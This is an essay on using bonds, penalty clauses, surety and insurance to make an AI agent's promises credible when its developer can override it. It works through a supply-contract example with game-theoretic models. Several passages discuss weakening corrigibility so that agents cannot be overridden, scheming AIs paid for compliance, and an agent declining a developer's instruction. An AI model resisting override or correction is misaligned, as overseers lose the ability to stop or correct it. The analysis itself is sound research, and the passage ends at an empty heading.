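# Bonds, Penalties and Insurance Behind a Developer's Promise Not to Override Its AI Agent

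## Why a developer's power to override weakens its agent's promises

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. It may search for goods, negotiate by message, place orders and pay for them, and it makes promises along the way. The company that builds or runs the agent (the developer) can nearly always stop it from keeping those promises, and the person, firm or other agent that receives them (the counterparty) knows this. One remedy is for the developer to deposit a bond, accept a contractual penalty or arrange insurance, with money paid out if the developer makes its agent break a promise. People and firms have used such arrangements for centuries. They are harder to apply to AI agents because the developer can use the same power to cheat a counterparty or to stop a dangerous agent.

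Suppose a developer's purchasing agent promises a supplier a year of orders. To fill them, the supplier spends $1 million on tooling and staff, money it loses if the deal ends early (L). A few months later, a cheaper source appears, and cancelling would leave the developer $2 million better off (G). Cancelling for that gain would be an opportunistic override. Stopping the agent because an intruder has taken control of it, or because the goods would injure someone, would be a safety override. The supplier loses $1 million in both cases and may be unable to tell which kind of override occurred.

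A supplier that expects the developer might cancel will take that into account before signing. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda describes credibility as the question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Here, the supplier has to judge whether the developer will let the deal stand. If it puts the chance of cancellation at 30 per cent, it expects to lose $300,000 and has to recover that in its price. If it thinks cancellation is nearly certain, it won't buy the tooling, and a trade that both sides wanted does not happen. The developer therefore pays more or loses the trade because it is free to cancel, even if it never uses that freedom.

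### The ways to override

The bluntest way for a developer to override its agent is to shut it down, which also stops its orders. The developer can also retrain the agent or replace it with a newer model that places its orders elsewhere. It can leave the agent unchanged and give it a contrary instruction. Or it can bypass the agent and have its legal department send a letter canceling the deal.

A developer can also override its agent quietly, by removing a power the agent needs to keep its promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of agents that promise what they cannot deliver, describes an agent's powers as its tools plus four properties: whether it can act after the conversation ends, schedule future actions, keep memory between sessions, and create obligations for third parties. The study deals with promises that the agent could never have kept. But a developer controls most of these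 properties, and a promise that was feasible when made can become impossible to keep if someone switches off the scheduler or wipes the memory. The fourth property matters most to the supplier. A message that reads "we will pay your invoices through December" describes what the developer's accounts department will do. *Empty Commitments* repeats a standard result from the theory of commitments, that one agent cannot directly commit another, so the supplier needs an undertaking from the developer.

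Safety researchers mostly don't want an agent to refuse when its developer overrides it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines corrigibility as an agent's amenability to correction, modification or shutdown by authorised humans, and *Corrigibility Transformation* applies the word to goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. Neither definition requires blind obedience. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* separates a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. This distinction does little to protect the supplier, because the developer is a legitimate principal. A corrigible purchasing agent might object to the cancellation, and might even decline to write the letter, but it would not resist being switched off, so its promise is only as reliable as the developer's.

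Often more than one party has this power. The developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, its operator and its end user may all have a say in what it does. If the developer licenses the purchasing agent to a retailer, the retailer can also cancel the orders, and a bond that covers only the developer's acts does not protect the supplier against those cancellations.

### Can a corrigible agent make a binding deal?

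A commenter on *Corrigibility*, a post that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano first published in June 2017, raised a conflict between corrigibility and binding agreements. Christiano used the word broadly, for AI systems that help people correct their mistakes, stay informed, and acquire resources and remain in effective control of them. The commenter began with the common hope that AIs might cooperate with each other better than humans do because they can be more transparent, but argued that if humans keep final control of the resources, they can override any binding commitment their AIs make. No AI could then trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user or operator.

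Suppose the supplier in the example has its own sales agent, which inspects the purchasing agent's code and weights and proves that it will keep ordering all year if left alone. The supplier still learns nothing from this about what the developer's finance director will do.

A reply in the thread argued that people had confused two problems, whether a human can delegate effectively to an AI and whether anyone can make a binding commitment. If any mechanism binds the human, that human can delegate to a corrigible AI, and nobody has to build an AI that disobeys. The logic seems right. A supplier dealing with a human purchasing manager also risks having head office overrule the manager, and no one proposes to solve this by making managers impossible to dismiss. But the argument assumes that a mechanism for binding the human exists. It also leaves little of the hope that started the exchange,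 because transparency between machines cannot raise trust above the level the mechanism secures.

The alternative is to weaken corrigibility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, says an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back is either impossible or costly. An agent that nobody can override makes going back impossible. The survey grants that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, but it counts this among the dangers because it gives people a reason to hand decisions over to machines. Its most extreme example is Perimeter, the Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, which left little chance to call off a launch once triggered.

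The survey's other example supports a different conclusion. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but chose to trust it. This is a reason to be suspicious of anything that makes people slower to override a system, and a financial penalty for overriding could do that.

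Under some proposals, the developer gives up only part of its power to override. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* considers agents that follow their principals' instructions except where those would violate a designated treaty. A purchasing agent built this way would ignore an order to break a listed contract, but the developer could still shut it down or retrain it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes AIs that commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. It warns that several parties could lock in incompatible demands this way. Another comment on *Corrigibility* considered a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two agents. Neither side could be allowed to correct it, which the commenter found a bit scary. The commenter imagined leaving correction to a judiciary. It would be acceptable for the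 judiciary to be slow and expensive because it would not handle everyday enforcement, but the commenter conceded that building it raises the same questions.

Giving the agent different motives does not solve the problem either. Economists call this strategic delegation: a principal appoints someone whose incentives differ from its own. A company might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in a market, so that rivals expect the manager to fight. A developer might likewise deploy an agent that puts a very high value on keeping promises. But *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on how future AI systems might bind themselves, points out that committing the delegate to its new incentives must already be credible. The supplier would need to know that the developer will not retrain the agent in March.

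Another forum discussion of the same conflict produced a more modest idea, escrow. The owner puts resources into what one participant called a "dumb incorrigible box" that releases them under set conditions. In the example, the developer leaves a deposit with an escrow company and tells it to release the money if the orders stop before the year is out. The developer no longer controls the money but can still shut the agent down at any moment, because only the box is incorrigible.

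The same participant suggested letting an agent make very short-lived commitments that no one can interrupt, such as a single purchase. That would protect the supplier on each order, but not the $1 million the supplier spends before the first one. Someone else proposed requiring every human party to an agreement to consent to an override. This would protect the supplier well, but it would also let a parts supplier veto an emergency shutdown.

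Escrow can depend only on events that can be observed. A missed order is easy to record, and a program on a blockchain could hold the deposit and release it without an escrow company. The reason for the missed order is much harder to establish, so a simple escrow arrangement will treat a shutdown to stop an intruder the same way as a switch to a cheaper source.

### Tying the developer's hands with money

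Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the classic account of why anyone would want to be bound. Companies have a legal right to sue and also a "right" to be sued, and a company without the second would struggle to borrow money. Being open to a lawsuit lets a company make promises that others can rely on. An AI agent can't do this alone, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing that a court could seize. Its developer can be sued, so the developer can make the agent's promises reliable by guaranteeing them.

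The threat of a lawsuit is only one way to back a commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several: physical constraint, a binding contract, sinking costs, repeated dealings with the same partner, and putting one's wider reputation at stake. Reputation is the cheapest for a developer and may be enough for small orders, but it is weaker when the stakes are higher. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do once the stakes are high. A year of honored $10,000 orders is therefore rather weak evidence to the supplier that the developer would keep its promise when it could gain $2 million by breaking it.

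In a 1997 article on how states signal their intentions, the political scientist James Fearon drew the distinction that matters most for bonds, between tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands when it creates a penalty that it will suffer only if it backs down, for instance by making a threat in public, where its own voters will punish a retreat. It sinks costs when it spends money at the outset that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. Both can impress an observer, for different reasons. A sunk cost suggests that the spender cares about the matter, but it does not change the later decision, because the money is gone either way.

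Suppose the developer spends $3 million advertising how reliable its agents are. When the cheaper source appears, cancelling still gains it $2 million, because the advertising money is already spent. If it had instead placed $3 million in escrow, to be forfeited on cancellation, cancelling would leave it $1 million worse off, provided the escrow company really does pay out. Only the deposit removes the incentive to cancel. In practice, a deposit also has a sunk cost, since the developer gives up other uses of the money for a year.

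Binding commitments can also make threats credible. A company could stake money on carrying out a price war, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make credible commitments is also an ability to make credible threats, and so to extort. The law blocks some of these threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. But a deposit held by a blockchain program can back a threat without any such legal check.

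Four financial devices can back an agent's promise. They differ in who pays the counterparty, when the developer hands over money, and who ultimately bears the loss.

| Device | Who pays the counterparty | When the developer parts with money | Who bears the final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Whoever holds the deposit | Before the agent's promise takes effect; the money comes back if the developer performs | The developer |
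| Liquidated damages | The developer | After the breach, willingly or under a court's order | The developer |
| Surety | The surety | A fee at the start, then repayment to the surety after a default | The developer, or the surety if the developer cannot repay |
| Insurance | The insurer | A premium at the start, plus any agreed share of the loss | Mostly the insurer, which spreads it across its customers' premiums |

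A bond here is money or another asset that the developer places outside its own control in advance and loses if a stated event occurs. When a blockchain program holds the deposit and takes it automatically, the forfeiture is called slashing. The money usually goes to the counterparty, though a bond can name someone else. Liquidated damages are a sum that the contract fixes as compensation for a breach. If the sum is far above the interest it protects, it becomes a penalty clause, which some courts refuse to enforce. That matters in the example because a clause fixed at the supplier's $1 million loss would repay the supplier in full and still leave the developer $1 million ahead.

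Under both surety and insurance, an outside company pays the supplier if the developer cancels the deal. A surety then seeks repayment from the developer, but an insurer usually does not. In Fearon's terms, the insurance premium is a sunk cost, because the developer pays it whether it keeps the deal or cancels it. Insurance can therefore protect the supplier while leaving the developer nearly as tempted to cancel as before, unless the policy leaves part of the loss with the developer or the insurer raises its price afterwards.

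### Promises made to the AI itself

A separate literature discusses promises in the other direction, from the developer to its own AI. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals with AI systems that may have their own goals but are not strong enough to take control. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, and humans promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it complied. The AI has good reason to doubt that humans will keep their promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* predicts that humans would have to offer more generous terms to make up for that doubt, much as the supplier adds its expected loss to its price.

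The AI is in a worse position than the supplier, however, because it cannot take anyone to court. Under the proposal, the developer instead signs contracts with people the AI trusts. They promise to follow the AI's wishes in spending the compensation, or whatever a court awards them if the developer fails to pay. This promise is not legally enforceable, so the AI has to trust them personally, and it would probably divide that trust among several people. The developer can also retrain the AI to which it owes the debt, a power it never has over a supplier.

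## Theory: how large the stake must be

A stake deters an opportunistic override when the developer expects to lose more by overriding than it gains (G). Its expected loss is the stake (D) times the probability that someone collects it (q), so deterrence requires qD > G, or D > G/q. In the supplier's case, cancelling is worth $2 million to the developer, so with an 80 per cent chance of collection, the stake has to exceed $2.5 million. If the developer posts a $3 million bond, cancelling costs it $2.4 million on average and leaves it $400,000 worse off than keeping the deal.

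This calculation does not depend on the supplier's $1 million loss. It also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk and leaves out any damage to its reputation. Risk aversion or reputational damage would make a somewhat smaller bond sufficient.

### Collecting the stake

The 80 per cent is the chance that the supplier notices that the developer stopped the orders, proves it to whoever holds the bond, and gets the money released. If those steps succeed 95, 90 and 94 per cent of the time, the combined chance is about 80 per cent. A supplier that would settle privately for part of the money weakens the deterrent further.

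Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes a field experiment on road building in Indonesian villages that suggests how much the later steps matter. In some villages, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty, and the share of road spending that went missing fell from about 28 per cent to 19 per cent. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly skipped procedures and missing paperwork, which did not prove theft. Relatives of local officials also became more likely to get jobs on the audited projects. Similarly, a developer whose supplier watches only for missed orders can still interfere with the agent by slowing it down or wiping its memory.

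Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, derived a related condition for police and other enforcers who might take bribes. In Olken's statement of their model, the state pays officials more than they could earn elsewhere and dismisses anyone it catches taking bribes. Officials stay honest if the extra pay is at least (1 − p)/p times the bribe, where p is the chance of detection. To avoid overpaying them, the state can charge an entry fee of the same amount, which acts as a bond.

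For a $2 million bribe and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the formula gives a stake of only $500,000, compared with $2.5 million for the developer. The developer's stake must be larger because it keeps the cheaper source even after forfeiting its bond, whereas a corrupt official who is caught loses the bribe. If the contract also took away the developer's gain, the bond could be much smaller, but someone would have to measure that gain.

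*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models a case closer to the developer's. A worker posts a bond and may then shirk, keeping the benefit even if the employer finds out. The bond must be at least the benefit divided by the chance of detection, which is again the condition D > G/q.

In both models, the cheapest arrangement combines hardly any checking with an enormous bond, because checking costs money and a bond returned at the end of the deal costs nothing. The supplier could let the chance of collection fall to 1 per cent and ask for a little over $200 million. Dickens and colleagues pointed out that employers don't do this. American businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security, and companies typically looked at every expense claim instead of checking a few and punishing abuse severely. The economists attributed this mainly to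 legal limits on penalty clauses and to the harm that harsh punishments do to morale.

Morale hardly matters between a developer and a supplier, but the law does, and so does the risk that whoever controls the bond will claim it wrongly. Dickens and colleagues thought this risk less important for the typical employer. Olken gives it as the reason a state shouldn't rely on very high entry fees, since the state would be tempted to dismiss officials without cause and sell their jobs again.

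Wrongful claims also mean that the bond must be larger. Suppose a developer that keeps its promise still has a 5 per cent chance of losing the bond. With a $3 million bond, keeping the promise then costs it $150,000 on average. The deterrent now depends on how much cancelling raises the chance of losing the bond, here by 0.75. The bond must therefore exceed $2 million divided by 0.75, or about $2.67 million. The $3 million bond is still large enough, but by a smaller margin. If the holder of the bond cannot tell a kept promise from a broken one, cancelling does not change the chance of losing the bond, and no bond deters it, however large.

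### An uncertain and growing gain

Nobody knows at signing what cancelling will be worth to the developer six months later. Suppose the gain averages $2 million and follows an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones rare. The developer gains by overriding whenever the gain exceeds its expected loss of $2.4 million, and the chance of that is e to the power of −2.4/2, or about 30 per cent. In the opening example, a 30 per cent chance of cancellation led the supplier to add $300,000 to its price. A bond that looked sufficient therefore leaves the supplier facing much the same risk, before counting any compensation it would receive.

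Cutting the chance to 5 per cent requires a bond of about $7.5 million, and each further halving adds another $1.7 million. This constant increase depends on the exponential distribution. The table compares it with a Pareto distribution, which has the same $2 million average but makes very large gains more likely. Here, the Pareto gain is never below $1 million, and doubling any threshold above that cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter of its previous value.

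| Chance that overriding still pays | Bond needed, exponential gains | Bond needed, Pareto gains |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | $3.0 million | $2.3 million |
| 5 per cent | $7.5 million | $5.6 million |
| 1 per cent | $11.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 0.1 per cent | $17.3 million | $39.5 million |

For ordinary levels of assurance, the choice of distribution makes little difference to the required stake. A supplier that wants near-certainty has to know how likely extreme gains are, but it will have seen few or none.

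The gain can also depend on what the other side does. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) studies the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Before playing, the players sign a contract under which anyone who betrays gives up a fixed sum, which nobody receives. Fligler proves that if this sum exceeds the largest gain from betrayal, cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do.

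In Fligler's numerical example, a player gains 1 unit by betraying a loyal partner and 5 by betraying a partner who also betrays, so the contract sets the penalty at 6. A penalty of 2 would be enough to deter a player from betraying a loyal partner, but both players would still betray if each expected the other to. A bond sized to the developer's gain in normal times could fail in the same way once the developer expects the supplier to default too.

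Fligler assumes that everyone knows the gains and that forfeiture is certain. Under those assumptions, how far the penalty exceeds the threshold doesn't matter, because nobody ever pays it. When the gain is uncertain, the excess gives the supplier a safety margin.

The gain from overriding a capable AI agent is especially hard to estimate, partly because the agent helps create it. A purchasing agent that searches widely and negotiates well is more likely to find a cheaper source, which makes cancelling an existing order attractive. Its deals may also grow. An agent may start the year ordering one component and end it supplying a whole factory, with later orders depending on the early ones. The developer sees these opportunities before the supplier, who may never learn of them.

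G should count only what the developer gains by breaking the promise, compared with the cheapest way of keeping it. This matters for retraining, because replacing the model behind the purchasing agent could be worth far more to the developer than the whole supply contract, in which case no bond sized to the contract would prevent it. If the new model or a clerk can place the remaining orders, the developer can replace the model and still keep the deal. The bond then only has to exceed what the developer saves by dropping the orders, adjusted for the chance of collection. If nothing else can do what the old agent promised, the full value of the replacement counts towards G, and the developer may be unable to post a large enough bond.

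A fixed bond can also become too small during the contract. If the developer's gain from an override starts at $2 million and grows by 10 per cent a month, it reaches $2.42 million after two months, and the $3 million bond no longer deters the override. After a year the gain is about $6.3 million, and the bond would have to be over $7.8 million.

One answer is to index the bond to something both sides can observe. For the supplier, a sensible index would be the gap between the contract price and the market price, multiplied by the orders still to come. Futures exchanges do something similar when they ask traders for more margin as prices move against them. The bond can also shrink as orders are filled, because a developer with one month of orders left usually saves much less by cancelling than one with nine. But the index will leave out any gain that does not show up in a market price, such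 as a better use for the agent's time.

The contract could instead require the developer to top up the bond at intervals. But the demand for more money comes when the developer is most tempted to leave, and a developer that has decided to cancel won't pay it. So a missed top-up has to count as a breach and forfeit the money already posted. The top-ups also have to come due while the existing bond is still large enough. If gains grow by 10 per cent a month, monthly top-ups would work, because the gain after one month is $2.2 million against an expected loss of $2.4 million. Quarterly top-ups would come too late. No schedule helps if a $5 million opportunity appears overnight, so the opening bond must be large enough to cover the largest jump in gains that the two sides think plausible between payments.

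### One bond behind many promises

The developer's agent could make the same promise to ten suppliers, with a single $3 million bond backing all ten promises. Overriding one promise would still be unprofitable on average, but overriding all ten would gain the developer $20 million against an expected loss of $2.4 million. Although ten suppliers are more likely than one to catch the developer, it could lose no more than $3 million even if collection were certain.

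To deter the developer from overriding all ten at once, the shared bond has to exceed $25 million, the same total as ten separate bonds. A shared bond saves money only if the chances to override come one at a time and the developer has to refill the bond after each forfeiture. Software agents are a poor fit for these conditions because one model may underlie every promise, and a single instruction or round of retraining can cancel them together. A new cheap source is also likely to undercut all ten suppliers at once.

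A shared bond's second weakness is that a developer that has lost the whole bond over one promise has no money left at stake on the other nine. In discussing severe penalties for employees, Dickens and colleagues recall the old objection that a thief who faces execution for taking $10 might as well take $10,000. The economists' remedy is to make the share of the bond forfeited depend on how serious the offence was. That works for a large bond but not for one of $3 million. If the contract splits that bond into tenths, overriding one promise costs the developer $240,000 on average and gains it $2 million, so the developer will no longer keep even a single promise.

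Each supplier therefore needs to know how many other promises the bond backs. Either a rule reserving part of the deposit for each contract or a public register of claims would settle this at signing. Without either, the developer can keep adding promises after the first supplier has bought its tooling, and each new deal reduces that supplier's protection.

### Late payment and missing assets

The payment deters less if the developer makes it only after a long dispute. Suppose a contract sets liquidated damages at $3 million and the developer could earn 10 per cent a year on its money. If a court orders payment after three years, the developer could cover it by setting aside about $2.25 million on the day it cancels. With an 80 per cent chance of collection, its expected loss is $1.8 million, less than the $2 million it gains by cancelling. Even with a two-year wait, cancelling would be slightly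 profitable. To deter cancellation despite a three-year wait, the damages would have to exceed $3.3 million.

If a developer that has posted a deposit cancels, the escrow company holds the money until the dispute ends, so even a developer that wins loses the use of it in the meantime. If the account pays no interest, a three-year dispute raises the expected cost of cancelling from $2.4 million to about $2.5 million. Delay therefore benefits a developer only if it still holds its money.

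A developer may also be unable to pay what it owes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard analysis of parties who are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot fully pay what a court orders. In Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a party with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it can lose no more than it has. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. If the firm must pay for any harm it causes, it takes no care when its assets are low enough, and more care as its assets rise.

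The same ceiling applies to an override, even though it is a deliberate choice. Suppose the developer signs the supply contract through a subsidiary that owns $1 million. With a $3 million penalty clause, the expected loss is $800,000, and raising the penalty to $30 million doesn't change it. The limit is the subsidiary's wealth when the supplier tries to collect, which may be less than it was at signing. The problem is worse when a company makes many promises, because it may be able to pay one penalty but not a thousand. Posting the money beforehand removes the problem up to the amount posted.

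Shavell also considers other remedies, such as making related parties liable. For the supplier, this would mean a guarantee from the subsidiary's parent company, which has its own assets and can control the subsidiary. Another remedy is compulsory insurance, since firms with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In the example with $30,000 of assets, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the insured would never have borne.

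Compulsory insurance guarantees that the victim gets paid, but it can make the insured party less careful. Shavell imagines an electric utility with a net worth of $200 million that must insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. If the insurer cannot see how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may cut training to save money, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk. If the insurer can observe precautions and set the premium accordingly, the utility again has a reason to take them. An insurer that covers overrides would likewise have to see why the developer overrode its agent.

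### The cost of locking money up

The models of Becker and Stigler and of Dickens and colleagues leave out the cost of tying up the bond money. If the developer could earn 10 per cent elsewhere and the escrow account pays 4 per cent, a $3 million bond costs $180,000 a year. For a developer that intends to honor the deal anyway, the bond is worth posting if it removes the $300,000 that the supplier would otherwise add to its price. A $7.5 million bond costs $450,000 a year, which is more than it saves, so it makes sense only if the supplier would otherwise refuse to deal. The developer should then compare the cost with its whole profit from the contract.

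Requiring large deposits also excludes some developers. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected harm is about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude people who could easily pay for the expected harm and might well have been careful enough. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also argues that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but can undesirably keep out parties with few assets. A bonding rule for AI agents would burden small developers most, and their reputations are often too weak to substitute for a bond. A surety would spare them from tying up cash, but it will hesitate to back a company that could not repay it.

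Better records can save the developer money by reducing the bond it must post. If they raised the chance of collection from 80 to 95 per cent, the smallest sufficient bond would fall from $2.5 million to about $2.1 million. At the same 6 per cent cost of capital, the developer would save roughly $24,000 a year and should be willing to spend up to that amount on the records. Small deals would save less, so they will rarely justify an elaborate system of proof.

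*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models how cooperation spreads when agreements cost something to arrange. Players meet in pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and they tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some players propose a deal first and pay a fee to arrange it. If the partner refuses, the two do not play. A partner who accepts and then betrays the proposer owes compensation. Other players try to exploit the proposers. Fake committers accept the deal and betray anyway, while free-riders cooperate when someone else arranges a deal but never pay to arrange one.

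In the simplest version, cooperating costs a player c and brings the partner a benefit b. Proposing deals holds up against all these rivals if the arrangement fee is less than two thirds of b − c and the compensation exceeds c plus three quarters of the fee. A player who betrays saves c, so c corresponds to G. With a gain of $2 million and a fee of $200,000, compensation must exceed $2.15 million. If victims collect only some of the time, the average payment must exceed that amount, as Han and colleagues note. If they collect 80 per cent of the time, the compensation owed must exceed about $2.7 million, a little above the basic $2.5 million because the proposer also has a fee to recover.

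Once the compensation passed the threshold, raising it further made almost no difference, and the level of cooperation depended on the fee. When proposers could ask their partners to share the fee, they could afford one three times as high. This suggests that the developer and supplier could split the cost of an escrow account to make deals that neither would pay to secure alone.

The model is less helpful on how large a stake can safely get. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* treats the fee as independent of the compensation, whereas the cost of a posted bond rises with its size. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a later review of this line of research, concludes that penalties must be high enough "but without being too high". The 2013 model gives no reason for that upper limit, because its players never break a deal by accident or lose money through a mistaken claim. A developer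 has to worry about both, and about needing to shut down an unsafe agent.

### Stakes on a bargaining position

A developer can also put a stake behind a demand. Before agreeing to buy anything, the developer could post a bond that it forfeits if its agent pays more than $80 a part. The supplier would then know that the agent has a reason to hold out. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that the tactic works only if the developer would lose enough by backing down, and that the two sides risk a stalemate if both would lose a great deal. The stake behind a promise has to exceed a threshold set by the developer's own gain, but the effect of a stake in bargaining also depends on the other side's stake.

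Vincent Crawford's 1982 model shows how the tactic can fail. Two bargainers each demand a share of a fixed sum at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the sum, each bargainer learns what backing down would cost it, then decides whether to hold firm or back down. Since neither knows its own cost when it makes its demand, both may risk a high demand and end up deadlocked. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reworked the model with costs that are either zero or prohibitive, drawn separately for each side. Deadlock was always a possible outcome, and when the prohibitive cost had a probability below one half, every equilibrium carried some risk of it.

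Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumed that backing down costs a bargainer more the more it concedes, and that both sides know these costs from the start. Under these assumptions, the two sides reach an agreement, and a bargainer's share rises with its marginal cost of backing down, the extra cost of conceding a little more.

Dutta obtained a similar result in a simpler game and gave the range of possible outcomes. If conceding a dollar costs each side an extra dollar, either side may get anywhere from a third to two thirds of the total. If the developer raises its own cost to three dollars per dollar conceded, its share lies between 60 and 80 per cent. When both costs become very large, the ratio of the two sides' shares approaches the ratio of their costs. Each side therefore has a reason to post more than the other, but the extra money does not make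 the eventual deal more secure.

These models suggest that two agents whose demands are backed by bonds should disclose the amounts before they start negotiating. The two sides reached agreement in Muthoo's model, where the costs of backing down were known, but could deadlock in Crawford's, where those costs were uncertain. The supplier should also read the terms of any bond the developer shows it, because a bond that forfeits $3 million if the developer pays more than $80 a part doesn't protect the supplier against a cancelled order.

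## Theory: who should receive the forfeited money

If a $3 million bond has an 80 per cent chance of being collected, a developer that overrides its agent loses $2.4 million on average, whether the money goes to the supplier, to an unrelated third party such as a charity, or to nobody. But the supplier is often the only party outside the developer that knows an order is missing, and the amount it would receive affects whether it reports an override, tries to cause one, or keeps quiet for a fee.

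| Who receives the $3 million | Supplier's average result from an override it reports | Least it would accept to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Gains $1.4 million | $2.4 million |
| A third party | Loses $1 million | Almost nothing |
| Nobody (the contract destroys the money) | Loses $1 million | Almost nothing |
| The supplier ($1 million) and a third party ($2 million) | Loses $200,000 | $800,000 |

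### Paying for a release

The developer can also offer to pay the supplier to release it from the deal. Both gain from any payment between the supplier's $1 million loss (L) and the developer's $2 million gain (G). At $1.5 million, each ends up $500,000 better off. Raising the bond from $3 million to $30 million doesn't change this range, because with either bond the developer will keep ordering if the talks fail. The supplier therefore only has to compare the offer with what those orders are worth to it.

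Such a release fully compensates the supplier and moves production to the cheaper source, so there is little reason to prevent it. The bond is still useful because it makes the developer pay for the release instead of just stopping the orders.

However, the prospect of renegotiation can do harm earlier. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, describes a programmer who agrees in March to build a retailer's website by September, then threatens in August to stop work unless the retailer pays more. With no time to find a replacement, the retailer may pay even if the threat is a bluff. Programmers who expect this can win contracts by bidding below cost, then raise the price later. A developer could likewise demand a discount by threatening to cancel. A bond large enough to deter cancellation makes that threat hard to believe.

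Who receives the money matters more if the developer cancels first and negotiates afterwards. A supplier that is due the whole bond won't drop its claim for less than the $2.4 million it expects to collect, so the developer still loses by cancelling. If the contract requires the money to be destroyed, the supplier gains nothing by reporting the override, so it might accept $100,000 to confirm that the orders ended by consent. The developer would then keep $1.9 million of its gain.

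*Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) discusses an architect and a builder whose contract punishes both if they give conflicting accounts of a project. Destroying the building would be a poor punishment, because the two would agree to spare it. A fine paid to a third party wastes nothing, so the three together have nothing to gain by cancelling it. But the third party has to find out that the money is due. The developer can pay the supplier to stay silent, and making a charity the recipient doesn't raise the price of that silence unless the charity can inspect the order records itself.

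Under Fligler's contract, nobody receives the forfeited sum. This avoids the problem because Fligler assumes that forfeiture is certain. A blockchain program that destroys the deposit after a missed order makes forfeiture nearly certain, as long as the supplier can't sign for orders that never arrived.

### Promises that outsiders rely on

Suppose a toolmaker has spent $1.5 million on equipment to serve the supplier and will lose it if the orders stop. Cancelling would then cause total losses of $2.5 million, more than the developer's $2 million gain. The developer and the supplier would still both profit if the developer paid the supplier $1.5 million for a release, and the toolmaker would bear its own loss. A bigger bond doesn't help, because the supplier can waive it.

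A toolmaker that foresees the release won't buy the equipment. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, analysed the same weakness in a contract that an established firm signs with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. Once the rival has entered, the firm and its workers may both gain by rewriting the contract. They will do so if they have the same information, so the rival can ignore the original. If one side has private information, the contract may still bind them enough to deter entry.

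The supplier, for instance, may not know what a release is worth to the developer. Suppose it thinks $1.2 million and $4 million are equally likely, makes one final demand, and holds a bond large enough to deter cancellation in either case. If it asks for $1.2 million, it is sure to make $200,000 after its own loss of $1 million. If it asks for $4 million, it has an even chance of making $3 million, which averages $1.5 million, so it asks for $4 million. If a release is worth only $1.2 million to the developer, the developer refuses, the orders continue, and the toolmaker keeps its business. If it is worth $4 million, the developer pays for the release and the toolmaker loses its business.

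An outsider must also know what the contract says. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, studied principals who hire delegates to act for them under contracts that outsiders can't see. If some contract would solve the ordinary problems of controlling a delegate, and the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort, the possible equilibrium outcomes are those the principal could have reached alone. Katz found that secret contracts can work as commitments when these conditions fail. The toolmaker faces a more basic difficulty, because the developer could show it a contract with a $3 million penalty while holding a private side letter in which the supplier promises to refund the money.

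Ignorance can also protect a commitment, if the party who must consent to a release is the ignorant one. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, analyze a game in which one player makes a generous or a mean offer and a second player accepts or refuses. The second player gets 3 from accepting a generous offer, 1 from accepting a mean one, and nothing from refusing a mean one. Before the game, the second player signs a contract with a third party, agreeing to pay it 1 more for accepting than for refusing. Accepting a mean offer is then no better than refusing it, so the second player can refuse without losing anything, and the first player makes the generous offer.

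If the third party could see that the offer was low, it would agree to drop the extra payment and share the gain from acceptance. If it can't see the offer, it may suspect that the offer was generous and that the second player just wants to pay less, so it refuses to change the contract. However, Gerratana and Koçkesen found that hiding the first player's move did not keep the commitment credible in another game, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

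### Requiring a third party's consent

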